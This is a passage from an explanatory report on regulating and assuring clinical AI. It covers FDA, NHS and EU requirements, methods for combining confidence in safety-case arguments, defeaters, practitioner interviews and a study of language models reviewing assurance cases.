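Delay can also hurt patients. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and 37% of the clinicians' initial notes at Penda raised a safety concern before the model gave any advice. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The officer said without the tool she would have sent the child home.

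One success cannot show that the tool helps patients on average, and the trial did not establish that it does. But the tool should be compared with the care patients would otherwise receive. A model that makes more mistakes than a specialist could still help in a clinic with no doctor, but might add only risk and delay in a well-staffed hospital. This comparison belongs in the ethics part of the BIG argument, because that part weighs benefits against risks for each group.

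The strength of this argument also depends on how independently the system acts. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient in model fees, and clinicians could reject its advice, so a clinic could try it while collecting better evidence. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, so some patients could benefit early if it worked, and researchers had a comparison group to test whether it did. A system that sends patients home without a clinician's review would need much stronger evidence before a similar trial.

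## What regulators require before a model is used

A developer with good test results, a hazard analysis and perhaps a trial still has to meet legal requirements before hospitals can use a model. The United States, Britain and the European Union all regulate some clinical software as medical devices, but they differ in who reviews the evidence and which documents they ask for. Within these jurisdictions, only the National Health Service in England asks for a safety case for clinical software in general.

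### When decision support counts as a device in the United States

American law excludes some decision support from its definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

| Criterion | What the software must do | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing | A model that reads retinal scans |
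| 2 | Work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines | A program that recommends drugs from a file of genetic variants |
| 3 | Give a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement | An insulin-dose calculator for patients |
| 4 | Let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software | A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its inputs |

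Software that fails any one criterion is a device. The FDA lists sepsis alerts as devices, although an alert that used only notes and single blood results might pass the first two criteria. It does so because these alerts give a specific diagnostic output and support an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

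The guidance also treats two otherwise identical programs differently because they predict over different periods. Both estimate the risk of a heart attack or similar event from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. If it predicts risk over a longer period, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, even though the program gives the doctor only one recommendation. This is FDA policy rather than an exemption in the law.

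The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the model's inputs, the data used to develop it and the results of its validation. The mammogram program in the table was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but its developer did not explain whether the test data were independent or which variables the recommendations were based on. A reviewer of a safety case would ask for much the same information, but a developer who discloses it to meet the FDA's criterion may avoid the agency's review, leaving the hospital and its clinicians to judge the evidence.

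That arrangement works only if clinicians check the advice. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they were not making urgent decisions, so haste is not the only obstacle to checking. The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends, so a program can remain outside the definition even if busy doctors accept its suggestions without reading them.

### Three routes to the American market

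A developer whose software is a device usually takes one of three routes:

| Route | Type of device | What the developer has to show | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | One similar to a device already on the market | It is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier device. | Often a test on recorded patients, sometimes none |
| De Novo request | A new type with low or moderate risk | It is reasonably safe and effective under rules that the FDA sets for that type. | Usually a clinical study, such as the 900-person trial of IDx-DR |
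| Premarket approval | One with the highest risk | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. | Usually a clinical trial |

The FDA decides what testing to ask for based on the risk. None of the regulatory routes sets one minimum sensitivity for all models or always requires a randomised trial.

Under the 510(k) route, a device that uses AI can be equivalent to one that does not if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This saves developers from repeating old research. But if nobody has shown that the earlier device benefits patients, equivalence is weak evidence that the new one does.

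Authorisation does not guarantee that a hospital can find a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) examined 903 authorised AI devices and found that 398 (44%) had either no clinical performance study or public documents that left the matter unclear. The FDA may have seen other tests of these products, but a hospital writing its own safety case would have to ask the manufacturer for the results.

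### The FDA's unfinished guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what developers should submit for a device that contains an AI model. A developer would describe where the development and test data came from, how many patients they covered and how experts decided the correct diagnosis. The developer would also give a confidence interval for every performance figure and report results for different groups of patients, hospitals and types of equipment, and for each alarm threshold that users can choose.

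In its advice on installation, the FDA asks developers to define terms such as "sex" in their instructions. A hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field with that label, but one may record sex at birth and the other what patients report. A model that uses this field could then receive the wrong input from a database that appears to match.

This guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA had put it on its "B-list" of lower priorities for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's separate guidance on change control plans is already final.

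In January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The agency's later guidance on decision support still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance, so the ideas remain available, but developers are less certain how the FDA will apply them.

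Guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after release. Its discussion paper proposed judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool like AI Consult would score low on independence because clinicians can reject its advice, but a missed emergency could still cause very serious harm. The FDA plans to draft guidance during fiscal 2027.

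### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA's only well-known experiment with assurance cases began with infusion pumps, a simpler technology than machine learning. After tens of thousands of reports of problems with the pumps, the agency found that manufacturers could have corrected many design faults while verifying and validating their products. According to the Federal Register (2014), it therefore proposed in April 2010 that manufacturers include a safety assurance case when they apply to sell a new or modified pump. It issued the final guidance in December 2014, after a trial of the approach.

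RAPS's *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps* explains that each newly developed pump should have its own case. The manufacturer has to cover nine kinds of hazard, including electrical and software faults, chemical contamination and user error. For instance, a manufacturer might claim that a nurse cannot accidentally set ten times the intended dose. The argument could depend on a dose limit in the software and a confirmation screen, with tests of both as evidence. A folder of test reports might contain the same results without explaining which hazard each one addressed.

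The agency added the assurance case to its demands, but the Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) reported that the final version of the guidance also appeared to soften the earlier expectation that manufacturers always carry out clinical studies. The quality of the argument therefore matters more, because reviewers may have no clinical results that could expose a false assumption.

It is unclear what the policy achieved. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* lists the guidance among its accomplishments, and the guidance is still in force. That shows the FDA carried out its plan, but not that patients suffered fewer overdoses. There appears to be no published study that isolates the effect of assurance cases. Such a study would be difficult because the agency also increased its scrutiny of pumps in other ways, and the number of adverse-event reports depends on how willing hospitals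 are to send them.

### What an ISO 14971 risk file contains

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a risk management file and recommends that developers follow ISO 14971. Manufacturers also use this standard in Britain and the European Union. Under the standard, manufacturers start with a plan that defines which risks are acceptable. For each hazard, they estimate the probability and severity of harm, then reduce the risk where necessary. They first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as an alarm, and finally provide warnings and training. They check that each measure works, judge the remaining risk and keep reviewing it after the device is sold.

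The file collects the records of this work. Suppose a company makes an ML component that scores adult patients on general wards every hour and alerts a nurse when it predicts sepsis. One entry in its file might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software does not alert staff to a patient with sepsis. |
| Harm | Delayed antibiotics, organ failure or death |
| Control | A low alarm threshold, and instructions to continue routine observations |
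| Check | The model detects 82% of cases in a test. |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable |

The entry shows that the manufacturer considered the hazard and acted on it. A safety case would also explain why an 82% detection rate is enough, whether the test patients resemble those at the hospital, and why nurses would keep up their observations once they had an alert. The manufacturer can include that reasoning in a risk file, but ISO 14971 does not require it to form a single connected argument. A safety case does not replace the risk file, because it starts from the file's hazard analysis.

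ISO 14971 covers all medical devices, so the FDA also recommends a companion document on machine learning. The FDA's draft guidance emphasizes the risk of misunderstandings. For example, a nurse who takes a sepsis score of 30 to mean a 30% risk could make a dangerous decision even if the model calculated the score correctly.

### Two safety cases in the English NHS

England has two mandatory standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that install their products. Both apply in addition to medical device law. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* gives the Health and Social Care Act 2012 as their legal basis.

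Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and prepare three main documents. The clinical risk management plan describes how the company will find and control hazards. The hazard log records how each hazard is discovered, controlled and then monitored. The clinical safety case report presents the argument that the product is safe enough. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier's documents are adequate if hospitals can use them to make their own informed risk assessment.

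The hospital then has to check that the manufacturer followed DCB0129 and assess the risks of using the product locally. For the sepsis alert, hospital staff would need to ask which nurse receives it at night, what happens if the laboratory system fails and how many alerts each ward can handle. This local assessment matters because hospitals can connect the same product in different ways, as three did in the prostate case.

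The safety case is closer to the methods in the earlier sections than anything the FDA asks of AI devices, but its value depends on how well it is reviewed. Under the standards, the manufacturer and the hospital each approve their own case, and no regulator licenses each installation as one would a nuclear site. A small hospital may have nobody who can challenge a developer's statistics.

NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* is meant to keep both standards practical to use and up to date with changes in healthcare IT. NHS England invited comments from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and will use them to revise the standards and the practical support for people who apply them.

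One complaint is that DCB0129 duplicates ISO 14971. 8fold Governance's *DCB0129 DCB0160 version 2*, a consultancy's commentary, notes that DCB0129 grew out of an earlier edition of ISO 14971, although many clinical safety officers treat the two as separate or even contradictory. It proposes that the manufacturer's existing risk file form the core of the NHS submission, with a short annex for British requirements. That would save work on the hazard log, but if the annex left out the safety argument, hospitals would receive a list of controls without the reasons for trusting them.

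### The AI Airlock and Britain's reform plans

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. It runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which its staff work with developers on the problems that real AI products create under the existing rules. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, a pilot year began in April 2024 and the second phase ended in March 2026.

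The second phase produced recommendations for new guidance on change control plans, how developers define a product's intended purpose, and how they test AI in laboratory diagnostics. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announced £1.2 million a year for a third phase, from 2026 to 2029. The programme helps participating developers and the regulator identify missing evidence early. But it covers only selected products, so it cannot replace review of the many others that hospitals buy.

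A larger reform may follow. The government set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations in September 2026. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the commission called for releasing new tools to patients in stages, monitoring them continuously, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers. A staged release would let hospitals collect evidence about alerts and staff before thousands of patients depended on the tools. These are only recommendations, so developers still have to meet the existing rules.

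### Two sets of European duties

In the European Union, a developer has to meet the Medical Device Regulation and, later, the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into risk class IIa, IIb or III. It moves up from IIa to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent company called a notified body reviews the evidence and issues a certificate.

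The developer has to support its claims with a clinical evaluation. For the sepsis alert, this would show that the measurements used have an established link with sepsis, that the software calculates the score correctly and that the score identifies sepsis in the intended patients. A class III device normally also needs a clinical investigation, which tests it on people. The developer has to keep collecting clinical evidence after the product goes on sale.

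The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it relies on AI and needs a notified body's review. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements resemble the four criteria in AMLAS. The developer must also keep technical records, make the system log its operation, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure.

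Under the Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule its output. Developers can meet much of this through design and training. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, the figure the eye clinic's safety argument needed.

These duties do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the August 2028 date applies to medical devices. This is one year later than the original date.

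Some devices may have to meet the earlier date of December 2027. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* points out that Annex III could include certain medical devices, and the annex lists systems for triaging emergency patients. A sepsis alert for general wards would have until August 2028. If its manufacturer also sold it for deciding who is seen first in an emergency department, it would be safer to prepare for the earlier date.

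### One sepsis alert in three systems

Suppose the company wants to sell its ward alert in all three markets. The main evidence it would need is:

| | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The FDA | An approved body if the device's class requires one, and each hospital | A notified body |
| Status | A device, because the alert supports urgent decisions | A medical device and a health IT product | A device, probably in class IIb or III, and later a high-risk AI system |
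| Performance | Equivalence to an earlier device, or evidence for a new type; results with confidence intervals, by patient group and site | Clinical evidence for the device mark, and test results that support the safety case | A clinical evaluation, and normally a clinical investigation for class III |
| Risk | A file that follows ISO 14971 | An ISO 14971 file, a hazard log and a safety case report from the company, then the hospital's own assessment | An ISO 14971 file, with evidence of data quality, robustness and human oversight under the AI Act |
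| Staff | Tests with users where the display helps to control a risk | The hospital's plan for who responds and what they do if the alert fails | Usability tests and measures against over-reliance |
| After sale | Reports of serious harm, and monitoring where safe use depends on it | Updated hazard logs from the company and the hospital | Surveillance and clinical follow-up |

The company could use one large external validation in all three applications. If it included enough sepsis cases from several countries and reported the timing of each alert, it would address many of the questions the FDA and the notified body would raise. It would not show whether an English hospital's nurses could respond in time, and only the English process clearly requires the hospital to examine this before use.

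None of the three regulatory systems in the table automatically requires a randomised trial of whether patients are more likely to survive when nurses receive the alert. A reviewer could ask for one, but the company might enter all three markets with evidence that its model predicts sepsis and little direct evidence that the predictions help patients.

### Whether the requirements are too light or too heavy

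Developers and their advisers often argue that regulation delays useful products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support had added conditions not in the law. The agency's commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes it as unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

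European manufacturers object to overlapping laws. During negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament supported moving medical devices to a part of the Act with fewer direct duties, but the final text left them under both laws. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* welcomed the delay to 2028, which the industry body had requested, but noted that the parallel requirements remain.

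Others think that the rules protect patients too little. Britain's National Commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents doubted that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such a call are not a representative sample, and the figure does not show which extra rules they wanted. The missing clinical studies for American devices are stronger evidence that the rules are too weak, because hospitals cannot check what they buy without those studies.

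The two complaints are partly compatible. Copying the same hazards into an ISO 14971 file and an NHS hazard log costs money without making the sepsis alert safer, while a test at a second hospital could reveal a dangerous fault. A regulator could therefore accept one set of risk documents and still demand better clinical evidence. Narrowing the definition of a device, however, removes the outside review along with the paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts that rules can be wrong "in either direction" and supports the FDA's idea of judging a device by its independence and the consequences of its errors.

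Models that hospitals build for themselves, like Duke's Sepsis Watch, are harder to regulate. Requiring a full commercial application could stop a hospital from improving a model for its own patients, but the staff who built the model may overlook its faults. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. A safety case could suit this approach if an independent reviewer had the power to stop the hospital from using the model.

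## How much confidence the whole argument gives

A regulator or hospital has to approve or reject a system whose safety case may contain dozens of steps, each open to some doubt. Confidence arguments at the assurance claim points help a reviewer judge these steps one at a time, but the reviewer still has to combine the judgements into a single decision.

### Combining three sub-claims

Suppose the eye clinic's safety argument needs all three of these sub-claims to be true, and a reviewer has this much confidence in each:

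| Sub-claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The model marks fewer than 2% of urgent cases as "observation only". | 0.95 |
| Clinicians overrule at least three out of four of these errors. | 0.90 |
| Each suggestion reaches the right patient's record. | 0.90 |

Confidence here means the probability a reviewer assigns to a claim being true. If the three sub-claims are independent, the reviewer can multiply their probabilities, which gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77.

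Independence is often doubtful. A developer who hurried the tests of the model may also have hurried the tests of the record matching, for example. A reviewer who doesn't know how the sub-claims depend on each other can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values, which are the Fréchet bounds. For n sub-claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ confidence that all are true ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

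The reviewer can work out the bounds by treating the true situation at the clinic as one of 100 equally likely possibilities. The first sub-claim is false in five of them, and each of the other two is false in ten. If these cases never overlap, at least one sub-claim is false in 25 possibilities, and all three are true in the other 75. If they overlap as much as they can, at least one is false in only ten, and all three are true in 90. The reviewer's confidence that all three are true therefore lies between 0.75 and 0.90.

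Confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. With ten sub-claims at 0.95 each, overall confidence is about 0.60 if the sub-claims are independent, and could be as low as 0.50 if they are not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the same calculation for a fragment of an argument with seven components, where 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in every component.

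A result of 0.77 means the reviewer sees a 23% chance that at least one sub-claim is false, not that 23% of patients are in danger. The clinic might be safe enough even if a sub-claim is false. For example, if the model's true error rate were 2.1% and clinicians caught 80% of the errors, the first sub-claim would be false, but about four urgent patients in 1,000 would wrongly go to observation, which is below the limit of five for the whole pathway.

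The calculation also leaves out the step from the three sub-claims to the main claim. If the reviewer is only 90% confident that the three together are enough, overall confidence drops to about 0.69. A confidence of 0.95 is also different from the 95% confidence level of a test, which allows only for chance in which patients the test included. A reviewer who suspects that some labels are wrong should be less confident in the claim than the statistics alone would justify.

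### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed Assurance 2.0, an approach to building and judging assurance cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. A reviewer should first check that the argument is sound, meaning that each claim follows from those beneath it and the evidence is strong enough. The next task is to look for reasons to doubt the argument and resolve them. Some doubts will remain, such as the possibility that two safeguards fail on the same day, and the developer has to record them and show that the risk is acceptable. The reviewer should accept the case only if no credible new information would change the decision.

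To judge the strength of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One such measure is:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

Suppose a safe model would pass the clinic's test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. A safe model is then 19 times as likely to pass, so a pass is good evidence of safety. If some test patients' records had leaked into the training data, an unsafe model might pass 80% of the time. The ratio would fall to about 1.2, and a pass would give the reviewer almost no evidence of safety.

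Numerical confidence comes last in Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby originally calculated it by multiplying, or by adding up the doubts to get the lower Fréchet bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use, because the results always end up very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. Their newer method uses a different formula for each way in which sub-claims can support a main claim. Applied to confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the formulas give:

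| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Clinical example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown. | The model, the clinicians and the record matching | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.75 |
| Each step relies on the one before it. | Staff notice drift, decide to act and switch the software off. | Product | 0.77 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk. | Three separate hazards | Average | 0.92 |
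| They support the same claim but may share weaknesses. | Three tests that use the same labels | Highest value | At least 0.95 |
| They support the same claim independently. | Three tests with different patients, labels and testers | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.9995 |

The same three inputs give an overall confidence anywhere from 0.75 to 0.9995, so the choice of formula can matter more than the inputs. A developer who wants a high figure could describe three related tests as independent, so a reviewer should examine that description more closely than the figure itself.

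The average estimates how much of the total concern the developer has dealt with. It can't be the probability that all three hazards are under control, because that probability is at most 0.90, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim.

In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. If the reviewer is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent enough, the formula multiplies the combined figure by 90%, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, although extra evidence for a claim should not reduce confidence in it. The reviewer would do better to ignore the code analysis and keep the 95%.

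When the dependencies are complicated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each item depends on others. Their example is software tests whose expected answers may be wrong, as a clinical reference standard may be. With invented starting values, faulty software passes 33% of the time. Requiring a specification from which testers can derive reliable answers reduces this to 13%. To build the network, a reviewer has to ask what the pieces of evidence have in common, and doing so may be more useful than the network's output.

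### Counterexamples to the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center examined 12 numerical methods in a 2016 report and a later paper. They altered the worked examples that accompanied the methods until the results became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples and reply to them.

One example argument has 20 sub-claims, 19 with high confidence and one with very little. Suppose the 19 are at 0.95, and the last, that results reach the right patients, is at 0.05. The average is still about 0.91. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject the argument as unsound before anyone calculated the average. That is a good answer to an extreme case, but a reviewer might accept a sub-claim at 0.60, and the average would then be 0.93. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessing each claim numerically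 can expose weak ones like this, but it will do so only if the reviewer looks at the individual figures as well as the average.

In another counterexample, the author raises the average by dividing the argument differently. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and ten small tests would each deserve less confidence than one large one. Fixed weights are a firmer defence, because the total stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller claims together keep the weight of the original claim.

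The last counterexample matters most for a clinical system, because it involves the completeness of the hazard list. In one of the 12 methods, lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies by confidence in the list, so the same change would reduce its result to almost zero.

These replies show that the newer method avoids some known mistakes, but not that its results are accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to collect many claims that reviewers had given 0.90 confidence and check whether about 90% were true. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no such test and treat the numbers as a supplement to the other checks.

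### Separating disbelief from uncertainty

A single probability can hide the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. Suppose a clinic has never tested whether its clinicians catch the model's errors, so a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that they do. At another clinic, 49 observations support the same claim and 49 contradict it, so the reviewer there also assigns 0.5. The first clinic needs to run a test, while the second already has evidence of missed errors and needs a better safeguard.

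Subjective logic, the method used in the earlier monitoring example, distinguishes the two situations. The untested claim has an uncertainty of 1. The other claim has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of only 0.02.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to a complete safety argument. They assign the three values to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and to the links between them. The rules for combining the values depend on whether all the sub-claims must be true, any one of them is enough, or several sources support the same claim.

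In the example, belief in three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The resulting belief in the main claim is 0.74, with disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the main claim reaches only 0.86, because each link in the argument adds a little uncertainty. A reviewer could conclude that better test data alone would not be enough and that the reasoning between the steps also needs support.

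Some of the method's rules assume that sources of evidence do not overlap. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several metrics come from the same data set. Sensitivity, AUC and calibration figures from one group of patients should not count as three independent sources. Each link also needs two sets of values, one for when the supporting claim is true and one for when it is false, and the second set is often hard to estimate from data.

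### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Reviewers can also build confidence by looking for defeaters, which are challenges to a claim or to the argument for it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that the argument doesn't establish the claim, whether or not it is true.

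| Claim and evidence | Rebutting defeater | Undercutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks fewer than 2% of urgent cases as "observation only", according to a test. | An audit finds 12 such errors among the clinic's last 300 urgent patients. | Some of the test patients were also in the training data. |
| Nurses respond to sepsis alerts within 15 minutes, according to a trial on one ward. | Records from other wards show a typical delay of an hour. | A researcher stood beside the nurses throughout the trial. |

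The two kinds of defeater call for different responses. After the audit, the clinic would have to fix the model, add a safeguard or withdraw the claim. After discovering the overlap between training and test patients, it would need a new test, which the model might pass. Defeaters can also be wrong. If the auditors had used records from an older version of the model, their finding would not count against the current one.

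A simple way to measure confidence is to count how many defeaters the developer has resolved. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a version by Goodenough and colleagues, who write the result as "x out of y". If a developer has identified 20 defeaters and resolved 18, the result is 18 out of 20, which is not the same as a 90% probability.

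The count is easy to understand but also easy to manipulate. A developer who adds 20 trivial defeaters and resolves them all can raise the count from 18 out of 20 to 38 out of 40, even if one of the two unresolved defeaters is the overlap between training and test patients. The count also omits defeaters that nobody has thought of. It is more useful for tracking unfinished work than for measuring confidence.

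Poor records make such a list harder to check. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things that developers should document. Their proposed card records who raised the defeater and why, which part of the system it affects, how serious it is, how the developer resolved it, what risk remains and when to review it again. For the overlapping patients, the card might show that the developer removed them and repeated the test, and that a new version of the training data would require another check. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two examples of their own and left user studies for later, so it isn't clear whether the cards would help reviewers find more problems.

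### What practitioners do in place of calculation

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. On average, the participants had 16 years of experience in assurance. They came from industries such as cars, defence and aviation, and three had worked on assurance cases for health systems or medical devices. Two analysts coded each transcript separately and then discussed their differences. The participants had gained confidence in these ways:

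| Method | Participants who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists based on standards or experience | 9 |
| Examining each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| A numerical method on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Some didn't know how to interpret a result, such as whether a rise in confidence from 0.82 to 0.87 means the system is ready to use. Others expected a regulator to ask how they had arrived at a figure such as 86%, and doubted that they could defend it. The amount of work also discouraged people. One method needs four numbers for every item at the bottom of the argument and three for every claim above, and a large case can have about 500 items.

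The 13 critics' doubts are consistent with Graydon and Holloway's conclusion, quoted by Diemert and colleagues, that numerical methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. But 11 of the critics knew about the methods but had not used one on a real system, so their opinions are not evidence of how the methods perform in practice.

Participants were more positive about defeaters. One described an organisation that had written safety cases for several releases of its product before it began to look for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, and about half of them were hard to fix. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop, because there is always another doubt to raise.

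The researchers recruited participants from their own professional contacts, so the figures may not apply to other practitioners. The study also shows which methods people use, but not which ones find the most faults. Every participant relied on review, but one thought the industry put too much faith in it. Only six said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 said they had used them to explain the state of the case to managers and others.

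### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Some critics object to safety cases in general. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that, because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The developer of a clinical system, for example, might describe a good result at one hospital in detail and explain away a bad result at another as a local problem.

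Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident illustrates another risk, that a safety case becomes mere paperwork. By his account, the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and he called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. His findings support both the critics, who say safety cases can create false reassurance, and the defenders, who say good ones save lives.

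Another common fault is to write the case after the design is finished, when the developer can document problems but can no longer easily fix them. Machine learning makes this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an engineer can sometimes study a finished system and determine why it should be safe, but that this may be impossible for a learned model because its structure doesn't show why. If nobody recorded why the team excluded certain patients from the training data, a later author may be unable to work out the reason.

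Hawkins replies that developers need a better process more than they need new diagrams or software. In his method, the developer writes one level of the argument about risk, looks for serious challenges to it, decides how to answer them and makes the necessary changes before going on to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the developer updates it when the system or its use changes. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified case for an insulin pump:

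| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory. | A confidence argument about how engineers write and check the document |
| Users might modify the pump. | Tests that show it is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the instructions. | Claims about training, checks and audits during use |
| Other pumps have caused allergic reactions, which the hazard log does not mention. | A new entry in the log and a new claim in the argument |

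The allergic reaction shows what the method can add, because the original argument covered every hazard in the log and would have looked complete. The developer of a sepsis alert could similarly search incident reports from hospitals that use other alerts.

This process makes it harder to leave the awkward questions until the end. It cannot remove confirmation bias, because the developer still decides which challenges are serious. Independent reviewers can correct for this if they have enough time and access to the data. Hawkins gives a worked example but does not compare it with cases that developers wrote in the usual way.

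Safety cases in general lack the same evidence. Diemert and colleagues found few studies of how people use them, partly because companies keep real cases confidential. In each of the five earlier studies they compare with their own, researchers asked between nine and 52 practitioners about their experience. Such studies can show that engineers find safety cases useful for communication, but not that safety cases reduce harm to people. The FDA's experience with infusion pumps also leaves it unclear whether they do.

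This gap doesn't show that safety cases fail, and a hospital can still ask for one because it makes assumptions easier to dispute. An experiment could test whether reviewers notice more of the dangerous errors with a safety case.

### Language models as reviewers

Reading a long safety case closely takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to review them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. They used four review criteria and three styles of instruction, and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

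The models found some real faults. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence and suggested adding pump tests and hazard analyses. But all four models sometimes fabricated details, such as parts of the argument that did not exist. They also missed duplicated labels that they had been instructed to list. Their average scores for the cases were similar, but agreement between their individual scores was at best slightly better than chance and often worse than chance.

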